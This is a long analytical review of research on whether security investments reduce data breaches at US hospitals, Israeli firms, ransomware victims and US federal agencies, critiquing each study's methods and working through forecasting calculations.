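A hospital can install an intrusion detection system and never train anyone to respond to its alerts. Organizational researchers call this symbolic adoption, which means acquiring a safeguard for appearance, perhaps to satisfy a regulator. Substantive adoption means building the safeguard into daily work. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) uses this distinction to explain why hospitals with similar technology have different breach records.

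Angst and colleagues' data cover 2005 to 2013 and about 80 percent of US hospitals, growing from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013. They measure investment as the average number of security technologies a hospital had over those years, out of a possible ten. They count 938 breaches, but one event can account for several of these. If any part of a health system had a breach, they recorded one at every hospital in the system, because more than three-quarters of the hospitals used a shared index of patients. This method gives 515 hospitals with a breach for 2005 to 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234.

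Across all hospitals, more technology was associated with more breaches. Each additional technology raised the odds of a breach by about 40 percent in 2005 and, on the model's estimates, about 60 percent in 2013. This effect's increase between those years was only marginally significant.

Angst and colleagues then allowed for two hidden groups. Nobody had measured how well each hospital used its technology, so they inferred the groups from the breaches, using a growth mixture model. The steps are roughly as follows:

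1. Assume that there are two classes of hospital, each with its own starting level of breach risk and its own trend.
2. Find the two trends, and the share of hospitals following each, that best fit the yearly records of who had a breach.
3. Give each hospital a probability of belonging to each class. A hospital with breaches in 2011, 2012 and 2013 probably belongs to the class with rising risk.
4. Test which characteristics, such as size or ownership, go with membership of each class.

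Breach risk rose steeply in one class of hospitals, which Angst and colleagues interpreted as symbolic adoption. It stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the other, which they interpreted as substantive adoption. For hospitals with an average number of technologies, the gap in breach probability between the classes was 1.5 percentage points in 2006, 9 points in 2009 and 38 points in 2013. A forecaster who knew only the number of technologies would therefore have given the same forecast to hospitals whose modeled risks in 2013 were about 1 percent and 39 percent.

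The high-risk class must be very small, though, because only 2.1 percent of hospitals had a breach in 2013. If the high-risk class had a 39 percent risk and the other class about 1 percent, the high-risk class could contain only about 3 percent of hospitals, or fewer than 200.

According to the article, symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or faith-based, to belong to smaller health systems, and to have generally less advanced technology. Angst and colleagues had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters too, because they prioritize research and training, but found the opposite. They suggest that research and training may require well-integrated systems.

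They also argue that the benefits of substantive adoption take time, because staff need training and new systems disrupt existing routines. In their results, the two classes didn't differ significantly in 2005 but did from 2006 on. This is only weak evidence of a one-year delay. The public breach list was new in 2005 and recorded 9 hospital breaches that year, compared with 202 the next, so the rise in recorded breaches may partly reflect better reporting. Dropping 2005 did not meaningfully change the overall results. But the model assumes a steady trend for each class, so once the trends differ, the gap will tend to widen whether or not hospitals are learning.

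### Can classes based on breaches explain breaches?

This approach is circular. The model sorts hospitals by their breach histories, so it is unsurprising that one class has more breaches. Calling that class "symbolic" doesn't show that its hospitals neglected their security systems. Those hospitals might have been more attractive targets.

Angst and colleagues have two replies. The first is that two classes fit the data better than one, and a model with three failed to produce a solution. But a two-class model can fit well even when hospitals differ by degree rather than falling into two groups, an interpretation they mention but don't adopt. The second is that six of seven hospital characteristics predicted class membership as institutional theory had led them to expect. However, characteristics such as size and teaching status affect a hospital's exposure as well as its management.

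It is also unclear which hospitals belong to which class. In the study's appendix, breaches are positively correlated with hospital size (0.28), advanced technology (0.25), teaching status (0.22) and health system size (0.21). Yet the article associates all four with the class that has fewer breaches. The appendix also prints the coefficients for class membership twice, with opposite signs but the same class label. The article may therefore have the two groups reversed. This evidence alone is not enough to classify a small for-profit hospital as a symbolic adopter.

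The estimates for each class raise another difficulty. The table shows how one additional technology changes the odds of a breach, as calculated from the published coefficients.

| Class | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantive" | 46% higher | 71% higher |
| "Symbolic" | 11% lower (not significant) | 45% higher |

Even among the hospitals presumed to be substantive adopters, those with more technology had more breaches. The two classes differ greatly in overall risk, but these figures don't show that adding a technology helped more in one class than in the other.

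Reverse causality could explain some of this, because the main measure averages technology over nine years and so includes purchases made after a breach. Angst and colleagues checked for this by relating technology in one year to breaches in later years, and breaches in one year to technology in later years. They report that the results hardly changed. That check doesn't rule out exposure, which could raise both purchases and breaches in every year.

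A better test would measure integration before breaches occur. Researchers could record what share of each hospital's accounts the login system covers, or how quickly staff respond to alerts, and then compare the hospitals' breaches over the following years.

### Different tools and different hospitals

*The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) offers a more concrete explanation for the conflicting results. Across about 45,000 yearly hospital records, security investment was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalized hospitals and more breaches at highly digitalized ones. A hospital that runs most of its work on electronic systems gives attackers more ways in, so the same controls have more to cover.

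Results also differed between two kinds of technology. Network controls, such as antivirus software and intrusion detection, were associated with fewer breaches by outsiders. Identity and access controls, such as biometric scanners and user authentication, were associated with fewer breaches by insiders but more by outsiders. One possible reason is that these systems put many permissions in one place, so an attacker who breaks into one can reach much more.

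The earlier studies counted different mixes of these tools. Kwon and Johnson counted five network controls and one identity control, while Angst and colleagues included several more identity controls, among them fingerprint scanners, iris scanners and single sign-on. Li and colleagues argue that this helps explain why Kwon and Johnson linked investment to fewer breaches and Angst and colleagues linked it to more.

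This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in how they counted breaches, which years they covered, and whether they separated purchases made before a breach from those made after it. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Still, a forecaster can use the finding about tools when reading a budget. If one hospital adds intrusion detection and a firewall while another adds single sign-on and a fingerprint scanner, the forecasts for an outside attack should differ, even though each hospital added two technologies.

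The link between a hospital's own technology and breaches by outsiders was weaker the more closely the hospital was tied to others through outsourced IT. Some of its risk presumably depended on systems that its security budget didn't cover.

### Joining a health data exchange

A health information exchange is a network through which hospitals share patient records. Joining one increases exposure, because an attacker may be able to reach one hospital's data through another. But joining also brings contracts, security standards and monitoring.

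Zhang (2022), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security*, models this tradeoff. β is how much a hospital's own protection reduces its risk, c determines the cost of that protection, α is the damage from a breach, and γ is how well the exchange's rules make the hospitals' protections reinforce each other. On its own, a hospital chooses a protection level of αβ/c. In an exchange with a second, identical hospital, it chooses αβ/(c − αγ), which is higher. If α and c are both 1, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.3, protection rises from 0.2 to about 0.29 and prevents an extra 4 percentage points of breach risk, so the hospital is safer only if joining adds less than that to the threat.

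Zhang used data on more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 to see which effect was larger. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in breaches at hospitals that joined with the change over the same period at similar hospitals that hadn't. Joining reduced the yearly probability of a breach by 1.7 percentage points, when the average probability was about 4 percent. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, which summarizes this research, reports a 35 percent reduction.

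Hospitals that joined an exchange also adopted more security technology, but only about 0.4 more applications on average. The exchange's rules probably mattered too. Members had to notify one another of breaches and fix the cause, and an exchange could cut off a member that refused. Hacking incidents and breaches of IT systems fell, while physical and insider breaches did not change significantly, which fits rules aimed mainly at electronic access.

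Zhang estimates that joining changed a hospital's breach probability by 3.3 percentage points minus 1.3 points for each security application it already had. The risk would rise by 2 points for a hospital with one application and fall by 3.2 points for a hospital with five. The break-even point is between two and three applications. An earlier purchase can therefore matter even if it brings no apparent benefit at the time, because it prepares the hospital for a later change.

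Joining an exchange also had a stronger effect in states with security laws for exchanges, where it cut breach risk by about 3.4 points. In Kwon and Johnson's study, by contrast, legal pressure weakened the link between proactive investment and breaches. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the state laws governed how exchanges protected data as they shared it, not just what hospitals bought.

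*Does Strategically Aligned Investment in Cybersecurity Systems Reduce Data Breach?* (Gorkhali, Chowdhury and Diouf, 2025) found a similar pattern in 24,587 hospital records from 2013 to 2017. Security investment had no significant relationship with breaches overall, but it tended to reduce them when a hospital joined an exchange.

Some of the evidence on exchanges is unfavorable. *Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk* (2023) covers 4,936 community hospitals from 2010 to 2017 and also uses difference-in-differences. It reports that sharing data electronically increased the probability of an IT breach by about 0.7 percentage points three years later. Long-term risk was higher for hospitals that exchanged data with outside providers, but not for those that shared only with inside providers.

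The two studies measured exchange and breaches differently, and the later one followed hospitals for longer. In Zhang's data, most hospitals that joined an exchange did so in 2013 or later, leaving at most two years to observe after the year they joined. The rules may have helped at first and then become inadequate as hospitals shared more data. A forecaster could reasonably expect some short-term benefit from joining but shouldn't assume a 35 percent reduction will last.

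### What a hospital's budget could have predicted

Suppose a forecaster in 2013 had to estimate a particular hospital's chance of a breach that year. The base rate was 2.1 percent, by Angst and colleagues' count. If the hospital had two more security technologies than average, the forecast would rise to roughly 5 percent, based on Angst and colleagues' overall estimates.

Much of that increase would come from exposure. Breaches correlated with the number of technologies (0.15) and with hospital size (0.28). For a forecaster who already knew a hospital's size, level of digitalization and teaching status, the studies do not consistently show whether a higher budget should raise or lower the forecast.

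Knowing when the hospital invested could improve the forecast. If it had made ten more units of proactive investment than its peers, Kwon and Johnson's hazard ratio would lower a 2.1 percent forecast to about 1.4 percent. The same amount of reactive investment would leave the forecast at about 2.1 percent, and the forecaster should probably raise it because the hospital had already had a breach.

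Evidence of integration might improve the forecast more, but the studies measure it only indirectly. Based on Zhang's average, joining an exchange with enforceable rules would lower a hospital's forecast risk of a reported breach from 4 percent to about 2.3 percent, at least for the first year or two. Neither adjustment moves the forecast by more than two percentage points, and most hospitals would have no reported breach that year, whatever their budgets.

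## Israeli firms and US ransomware victims: spending that follows attacks

The hospital studies could not settle whether security technology prevents breaches, because hospitals may buy it after a breach or because criminals already target them. Two studies by overlapping research teams each examine one direction of cause and effect. Gandal and colleagues use a survey of Israeli firms to estimate how security controls change the chance of an incident. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) uses data on US ransomware victims to estimate how an attack changes the controls a firm has. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays.

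### The Israeli survey

Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran the survey from July 2020 to March 2021 for the National Cyber Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. It sent the questionnaire to 2,500 of the country's 29,825 private businesses with more than ten employees, leaving out agriculture, finance, education and health. The law required firms to answer, and 81 percent did. They reported which of 20 controls they used and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

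Gandal and colleagues analyzed the 993 firms that knew of the security guidance the directorate had issued in June 2017. These firms used 15 of the 20 controls on average, and 46 percent had handled an attack. That share was above 80 percent among large firms in high-risk industries with a significant online presence, and about 20 percent among small firms without such a presence. This roughly fourfold difference between more and less exposed firms does not account for the controls they used.

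The plain regression adjusts for revenue, number of employees, industry and use of online services. Each additional control is associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having handled an attack. Together, these variables explain only 11 percent of the variation in incidents.

To get closer to cause and effect, Gandal and colleagues use the 2017 guidance as an instrument. They compare the 384 firms that said they had fully implemented it with the 609 that had done so partly or not at all. The calculation has the same form as the earlier example of a lottery for two-factor login:

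1. After the same adjustments, firms that implemented the guidance used 1.24 more controls than the others.
2. They were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled an attack, a figure that follows from the published coefficients.
3. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives a reduction of 4.7 points per control.

The standard error is 2.8 points and the p-value is 0.09. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of just under 1 point, so the evidence favors a reduction but leaves its size very uncertain.

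The two regressions have different uses. An outsider comparing two otherwise similar firms should expect the one with 18 controls to be about 12 percentage points more likely than the one with 13 to have handled an attack in the past year. For a manager deciding whether to go from 13 controls to 18, the relevant figure is the instrumented estimate, which implies that the increase would lower the firm's chance of having to handle an attack by about 23 points.

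### How much the six basic controls do

Gandal and colleagues also look at six controls that are fairly easy to adopt: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. Only 37 percent of the firms had all six. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online, having all six cuts the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent.

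The 38-point estimate is calculated from the same 5.8-point gap, so it is not a second, stronger result. Firms that implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to have all six controls, and 5.8 divided by 0.154 is about 38. The standard error is 22 points, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

The model also subtracts 38 points from every firm's chance if it has the six controls, whatever its starting level. By the published coefficients, the controls take a small firm with none of the exposure characteristics from 26 percent to minus 12 percent, and a large firm with all of them starts at 106 percent. The fall from 80 to 42 percent shows the average effect at a starting level where both figures are possible probabilities. It isn't separate evidence about the most exposed firms, and a forecaster shouldn't subtract 38 points from a low base rate.

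### Is the guidance a good instrument?

The guidance is more than 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues don't assume that firms followed it exactly. They treat a claim of full implementation as a sign of vigilance. The estimate is then right only if vigilance reduces incidents solely through the controls. They consider this reasonable, but vigilant managers may also train staff better, respond to alerts faster, or keep fewer systems open to the internet. With a single instrument, they can't use the data to rule this out.

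Among firms with all six basic controls, 47 percent of those that had implemented the guidance had handled an attack, compared with 65 percent of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since many firms in the second group probably bought their controls after an attack. But the same gap would appear if vigilance protected firms in ways not covered by the six controls.

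Even a small effect of this kind would change the estimate a lot. If vigilance lowered the chance of an incident by 4 points through better training and faster responses, the controls would account for only 1.8 of the 5.8 points. The estimate would fall from 4.7 to about 1.5 points per control, and from 38 to about 12 points for the six basic controls.

Another problem is that firms didn't report when they implemented the guidance. The survey covers incidents from 2019 or later, two years after the guidance came out, but a firm attacked in late 2019 might have implemented it in early 2020 as a result. Gandal and colleagues reply that such firms would make their estimate too small by adding attacks to the group that implemented the guidance. They support this reply with a statistical method for imperfect instruments.

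They call the estimate conservative, and they are right about late implementers. If 10 of the 384 firms had acted only after an attack, moving them to the other group would widen the unadjusted gap in incidents from 7 points to about 9. But vigilance that reduces incidents in other ways biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger, so the estimate may not be conservative overall.

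It is also unclear how far the result applies to successful attacks, because the survey counts failed attempts too. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. An email filter might lower the count by stopping attacks before anyone has to deal with them, without preventing any successful break-ins.

Like most of the hospital studies, this one measures controls rather than spending. It supports the claim that controls reduce incidents, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an extra dollar of security spending.

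### What ransomware victims added

Hajizada and colleagues studied 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. They matched each one with a firm in the same detailed industry category, with a similar number of employees and no disclosed attack. The researchers used a commercial database to find which of 507 security products each firm used in 2018 and in 2022. They sorted the products into the five functions of a widely used US government framework: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them, and recovering.

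The study used difference-in-differences, the method that Zhang applied to hospitals joining data exchanges. Victims covered an average of 1.54 of the five functions in 2018 and 2.42 in 2022, an increase of 0.88. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because firms without a disclosed attack went from 1.51 to 1.93, an increase of 0.42. The difference between the two increases, 0.47 when calculated from unrounded figures, is the estimated effect of the attack, or roughly one extra function for every two victims.

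| Measure | Victims, 2018 | Victims, 2022 | Other firms, 2018 | Other firms, 2022 | Extra increase among victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Number of security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.51 (not significant) |

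The four core categories are firewalls, login and access management, protection for individual devices, and software that collects and analyzes security logs. Victims extended their coverage of these categories, while coverage at the other firms stayed the same.

Victims in the sample bought more products than other firms, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than three extra products, so the sample is too small to tell whether victims generally buy more. Hajizada and colleagues give more weight to breadth, because a second firewall raises the product count without covering anything new.

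The 2018 columns may be the most useful part of the table for a forecaster. Before the attacks, future victims and other firms had nearly identical security on all four measures. So among firms of similar size in the same industry, the number and range of security products did little to predict which would be attacked. By 2022 the victims had broader security than the other firms because the attacks had led them to expand it, an example of reverse causality.

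The estimate assumes that, without the attacks, victims would have added coverage at the same rate as the other firms. Similar starting points make this more plausible, but the study has only one year of data from before the attacks, so it can't show whether the two groups' coverage was already changing at different rates. The database also changed its product classification between 2018 and 2022, which could bias the estimate unless the change affected both groups alike. Some comparison firms may also have had attacks they never disclosed, which would make the estimated effect too small.

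Hajizada and colleagues also report that victims shifted toward the largest security vendors and toward "platform" vendors, which sell products in at least two categories. The evidence for the shift to platform vendors is weaker than it first appears. Victims went from 0.76 platform products to 7.31, and the other firms from 1.04 to 7.25, ending almost level. The significant result comes from a regression on the logarithm of each count plus 0.01. On that scale, going from no products to one counts for more than twice as much as going from one to seven. The result may therefore mostly reflect victims that had no platform products in 2018 and then caught up.

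Even after an attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions. Of all the business sites in the 2022 database, only about 2 percent had products for all five, although the database may miss some products. An attack makes a firm more likely to add safeguards, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that it will fill every gap within two or three years.

### Which breaches lead to more spending

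Some breaches prompt much more spending than others. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, studied 722 UK firms that described their most disruptive breach of the past year in government surveys from 2018 to 2020. Only 4.2 percent, about 30 firms, said they had responded by increasing security spending.

The firms placed the cost of the breach on a 12-step scale, from less than £100 to £5 million or more. Costlier breaches were more likely to lead to higher spending, especially when someone outside the firm, such as a customer or a bank, had discovered the breach. In those cases, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a spending increase by about 1.7, compared with only about 1.1 when the firm had found the breach itself.

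A breach costing £20,000–£50,000 is three steps above one costing £1,000–£5,000. By these estimates, that difference would raise the odds of a spending increase nearly fivefold if an outsider found the breach and by about 40 percent if the firm did. Shaikh and Siponen suggest that when an outsider finds a breach, managers learn that their own monitoring has failed. But the data include only about 30 spending increases, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of discovery is fairly weak.

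Public attention may also affect what firms spend money on. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared online job advertisements from 1,435 US firms that had a breach with those from about 88,000 that had not. A breach raised the chance that a firm would advertise a cybersecurity job by about two percentage points, and the effect was largest three months after the breach was announced. Breaches of paper records and other physical data had no such effect, which makes it less likely that firm growth alone explains the result.

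Firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise legal and public relations jobs. Bana and colleagues call this symbolic hiring because it deals with the aftermath of a breach rather than its cause. When news coverage and online searches about a breach rose sharply, firms shifted their hiring toward security staff. A forecaster might therefore expect a widely reported breach to lead more firms to adopt controls than a breach of the same size that got little coverage.

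Their figures also show why a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. In the six months after a breach, affected firms posted 31 percent more advertisements for cybersecurity jobs than in the six months before. But they also posted 26 percent more job advertisements overall, so most of the increase was general growth in hiring.

### When the response is outside the security budget

A company may respond to a breach by replacing the old system that let the attacker in, and the cost of that may appear under IT instead of security. Li, Leung and Yue (2023), in *Where is IT in Information Security?*, followed 311 US-listed firms for eight years to see how IT investment and breaches affect each other. They used a panel vector autoregression, which relates each variable to the past values of all of them. In simplified form:

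investment this year = a × investment last year + b × breaches last year

breaches this year = c × investment last year + d × breaches last year

b measures spending that follows breaches, and c measures breaches that follow spending. Separating the two improves on comparing totals for the same year. It still doesn't prove cause and effect, because a firm that expects more attacks may invest before they arrive, which would make spending look less effective in c than it is.

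Li, Leung and Yue found that firms' responses to breaches depended on their awareness of threats and of countermeasures, which they measured by counting security-related terms in the firms' regulatory filings. Firms that were more aware of threats responded by investing more in IT than in security. Firms that knew more about countermeasures made better use of IT investment, which protected them more fully than security spending alone. The measure is imperfect, since a company can write about security without knowing much about it.

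If the finding is right, security's share of a company's IT budget can fall even as the company becomes safer. For example, a company might spend $10 million of its $100 million IT budget on security, then spend another $20 million after a breach to replace an insecure customer database. Security's share would fall from 10 to 8.3 percent, although the company would probably be safer.

But a larger IT budget doesn't always mean new systems. *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that firms invested more intensively in IT after a breach but made fewer new IT investments. It attributed the second result to threat rigidity, the tendency of an organization under threat to avoid change. In hospitals, the response may not show up in the IT budget. *Do hospital data breaches affect health information technology investment?* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2024) associated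 breaches with a 66 percent increase in employed IT staff but no change in IT operating or capital expenses.

### Plans to spend after a breach

The best-known figures on spending after breaches come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. According to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), 49 percent of 600 breached organizations planned to invest in security afterward, down from 63 percent in 2024. *Only 49% of companies to increase cyber budget after a breach* (Leyden, 2025) quotes security executives whose explanations differed. Some thought boards had grown used to breaches or were relying on insurance, and others thought companies were trying to make better use of the tools they had.

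The share rose back to 64 percent of 602 organizations in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), about where it had been two years earlier. Unless boards changed their minds twice in two years, the 2025 figure of 49 percent was probably a temporary dip or a product of that year's sample. A forecaster who had treated it as the start of a trend would have been wrong.

These percentages are far above the 4.2 percent in the UK data, partly because the breaches IBM studied cost much more. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million in 2025, while the typical UK firm reported a cost of around £1,000. IBM's respondents also reported what they planned to do, while the UK firms reported what they had already done. IBM, which sells security products, doesn't report how many of the planned increases took place.

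The 2026 study included a second survey, in May, about spending in response to a threat rather than a breach. Of the original 602 organizations, 456 replied, and 356 of those had heard about the cyber capabilities of the most advanced AI models. IBM reports that 85 percent planned to increase security spending after learning of these capabilities. If that means 85 percent of the 356, it is about 303 organizations, or half of the original group. All the organizations surveyed had recently suffered a breach, so the figure doesn't show how companies without one reacted.

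### What a sudden budget rise tells a forecaster

When a company's security budget jumps for no stated reason, the evidence suggests that the company is more likely to be adding controls, which lowers its estimated risk, but also more likely to have had an incident that outsiders don't know about, which raises it. The table illustrates this with 1,000 invented companies, 200 of which had a serious incident in the past year. Half of those 200 raise their budgets sharply, as do 15 percent of the other 800. Companies with a recent incident have a 30 percent chance of another next year, because they are more exposed, and the rest have a 10 percent chance. For companies that raise their budgets, the new spending then cuts that chance by a fifth.

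| | Sharp budget rise | No sharp rise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a recent incident | 100 | 100 |
| Companies without one | 120 | 680 |
| Share with a recent incident | 45% | 13% |
| Chance of an incident next year, without new spending | 19% | 13% |
| Chance of an incident next year, with new spending | 15% | 13% |

The spending reduces risk, but the companies that raised their budgets are still more likely to have an incident next year than those that did not. They would become the safer group only if the new spending removed more than about a third of their risk. A forecaster who doesn't know why a budget rose should therefore raise the probability that new controls will be in place, but should not automatically lower the probability of an incident.

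As in the earlier example of a new law, the second adjustment can reverse depending on why spending rose. If all 1,000 companies had to raise their budgets, the same spending would lower the forecast for each from the overall average of 14 percent to about 11 percent. Budget increases in 2026 may be somewhat closer to this case than earlier increases were, if news about AI-driven attacks is prompting companies to spend whether or not they have had an incident.

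## US federal agencies: new systems against upkeep of old ones

Replacing an old system can make an organization safer, even if the cost appears under IT instead of security. Researchers can test whether such spending predicts incidents at US federal agencies, which have published both incident counts and budgets that separate new systems from the upkeep of old ones. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, matched the two for 24 large agencies, including all the cabinet departments and NASA. They found that an agency had fewer incidents after spending a larger share of its IT budget on new systems, while its security spending had no consistent link with incidents.

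### Matching budgets with incident counts

The spending figures come from the Federal IT Dashboard, a public website. The incident counts come from annual reports to Congress for fiscal years 2012 to 2015, which give 96 yearly records. Agencies reported an average of 1,964 incidents a year, ranging from 3 to 11,263. The incidents include phishing, malicious software, lost laptops and mishandled paper records.

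Pang and Tanriverdi's main measure is the share of an agency's IT spending over the previous five years that went to developing, modernizing or substantially improving systems. For incidents in 2014, it covers spending from 2009 to 2013. The share averaged 23 percent and ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with the rest going to operation and maintenance. It is only a rough guide to the age of an agency's systems, because it includes major improvements to a 40-year-old system but excludes the cost of running a system built last year.

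In simplified form, the main model is

log(incidents) = β × new-systems share + agency effect + year effect + other factors.

The agency effect accounts for anything about an agency that stays the same, such as a mission that always attracts spies. The year effect accounts for changes that affect all agencies at once. The other factors include the agency's budget, staff and security spending. β measures whether an agency had fewer incidents, relative to other agencies, in years when its new-systems share was higher.

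The 2017 estimate of β is −0.052, so each extra percentage point multiplies incidents by e^(−0.052), a reduction of about 5 percent. Pang and Tanriverdi checked this result with a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and got 4.6 percent. *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks*, the version they published in 2022, reports a reduction of 5.6 percent.

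The spending comes before the incidents, which makes reverse causality less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, an agency attacked in 2010 might buy new systems in 2011 and still be a target in 2014.

### What a ten-point shift would imply

If the relation held over a ten-point shift, the reductions would compound, and incidents at the average agency would fall by about 41 percent (e^(−0.52) ≈ 0.59), from 1,964 to about 1,170 a year. The table gives the same calculation for other versions of the estimate.

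| Version | Fewer incidents per extra point | Implied by ten extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, five-year share | 5.1% | 41% |
| Seven-year share | 5.0% | 40% |
| Three-year share | 0.8% | 8% |
| Poisson count model | 4.6% | 37% |
| Without the smaller independent agencies | 3.1% | 27% |
| 2022 article | 5.6% | 44% |

The data provide little evidence about shifts this large, because the five-year share moves slowly. The figures for 2012 and 2015 both include spending from 2010 and 2011. For an agency with a steady IT budget to gain ten points between those dates, its new-systems share would have to average about 17 points higher in the three years added than in the three years dropped. A sudden shift could also do harm if the agency took the money from maintaining old systems before their replacements were ready.

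The three-year result is a more serious problem. The three-year estimate is less than a sixth of the main one, although Pang and Tanriverdi write that changing the window made no substantial difference. Large IT projects take years to finish, so older spending may matter more, but an estimate that depends this much on the choice of window can't support a precise forecast.

The model's 5 percent figure comes from comparing each agency with itself in other years, so a forecaster can't use it to predict that an agency with a 30 percent share will have fewer incidents than one with 20 percent.

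### Security spending as a weaker predictor

The results for security spending depend on the method. Doubling security spending was associated with about 15 percent more incidents in the main model, about 6 percent fewer in the Poisson model, and almost no change when Pang and Tanriverdi left out the smaller independent agencies. A higher share of spending on new systems was associated with fewer incidents in all three analyses.

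The comparison isn't entirely fair. The new-systems share covers the previous five years, while the security figure appears to be for the same year as the incidents, so it may include money agencies spent in response to them. A five-year record of security spending might have done better.

Security projects included in the new-systems figure don't explain the reduction. Security-related projects made up only about 2 percent of IT spending, and when Pang and Tanriverdi excluded them, the reduction per point was still 4.8 percent. The share of spending that went to new systems was also more clearly linked to total incidents than the dollar amount was.

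One likely reason is that security tools can't fix some weaknesses in old systems. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization. Seven have known security vulnerabilities. One of the seven, at the Environmental Protection Agency, runs on hardware that its manufacturers no longer support, and the agency can't fix the vulnerabilities without modernizing the system. Even heavy spending on monitoring wouldn't remove them. A budget line labeled "security" would include the monitoring but might leave out the modernization, so a forecaster may learn more from what the money buys than from the label.

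### Cloud computing and governance

Pang and Tanriverdi expected agencies to have fewer incidents when they moved systems to the cloud, where an outside company runs them. Such a company can hire better security staff than an agency, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. In the 2017 draft, the share of IT spending that went to the cloud had no significant link with total incidents. But each additional percentage point was associated with 1.5 percent fewer policy violations, such as emailing personal data without encryption, and about 1 percent fewer incidents of phishing, malicious software, and lost or stolen equipment. The 2022 article, however, reports a link between cloud migration and fewer incidents overall.

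The cloud figures are for the same year as the incidents, so it is harder to tell which came first. Moving to the cloud also doesn't guarantee that an agency will set up its controls there. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75 percent of federal civilian agencies missed a deadline for securing their cloud systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set the deadline but had no power to enforce it.

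Pang and Tanriverdi measured governance with the 0-to-100 scores that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, gave each agency's security management. The inspectors checked, for instance, whether an agency closed accounts that people no longer needed. Agencies with higher scores had fewer incidents in total, but this link was only marginally significant. The link with fewer cases of unauthorized access and lost equipment was stronger.

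Spending on new systems also made less difference to those two kinds of incident at agencies with high scores. Pang and Tanriverdi conclude that modernization and good governance can partly substitute for each other. They found a similar pattern in publicly reported breaches of personal data. Based on the published coefficients, the link between spending on new systems and fewer breaches was about 40 percent as strong at an agency scoring 90 as at one scoring 50. A forecaster should therefore give spending on new systems more weight when an agency's security management is poor.

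### Are old systems safer because few attackers know them?

Some officials and IT professionals argue that old systems are "secure by antiquity". Many of these systems have few connections to outside networks, and few attackers know COBOL, the decades-old language many of them are written in. Poor documentation also makes their flaws harder to find. Representative Darrell Issa reportedly called COBOL systems "pretty much hack-proof".

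Old systems often hold decades of valuable records, lack modern login controls, and no longer get fixes from their makers. Intruders stole personal information on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which announced the breach in 2015. A congressional investigation found that the agency's 30-year-old COBOL system was too outdated to encrypt the data.

Incidents fell as the share of spending on new systems rose, the opposite of what should happen if old systems protected whole agencies. But the reports don't show which systems the attackers got into, so the study can't test whether a particular old system is safer than a new one. In CyberScoop's *Legacy IT makes federal agencies less secure, study says*, Pang accepted that an individual old system might be safer, but argued that old systems make the whole organization more complex and exposed. For example, an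 isolated mainframe might be hard to break into while the software that connects it to a newer website leaks its data.

The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list, which hospital researchers also used, gives weaker evidence against the antiquity argument. It draws on media, law enforcement and other online sources, so it depends less on what agencies choose to report. From 2011 to 2016, each extra percentage point in the new-systems share of spending was associated with only about 1 percent fewer breaches of personal data, and the reduction came from accidental disclosures. Breaches by hackers, malicious software or insiders, which matter most to the antiquity argument, had no significant link with the new-systems share overall. These breaches were rare, at about one per agency every five years, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

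### Better systems or better management?

Well-run agencies may modernize more and also have fewer incidents for other reasons. The model's agency effect controls for lasting differences in management, but not for changes over time. If a capable new chief information officer replaces old systems and also improves staff training, the estimated effect of the new systems may include the effect of the training.

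The results for paper records suggest that something like this happened. About 30 percent of the reported incidents involved printed material, such as personal information that staff had mishandled. An extra percentage point of spending on new systems was associated with 7 percent fewer of these incidents, a larger reduction than for incidents overall. Pang and Tanriverdi see this as a sign that old systems are vulnerable even to non-cyber incidents. It seems more likely that management or reporting changed at the same time, since a new computer system does little to stop staff from losing paper files.

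The link between new systems and fewer incidents didn't weaken when Pang and Tanriverdi added the inspectors general's scores to the model, which is some evidence against this explanation. But many of the inspectors' questions were about whether an agency had documented its policies and procedures, so the scores may miss much of what makes an agency well run.

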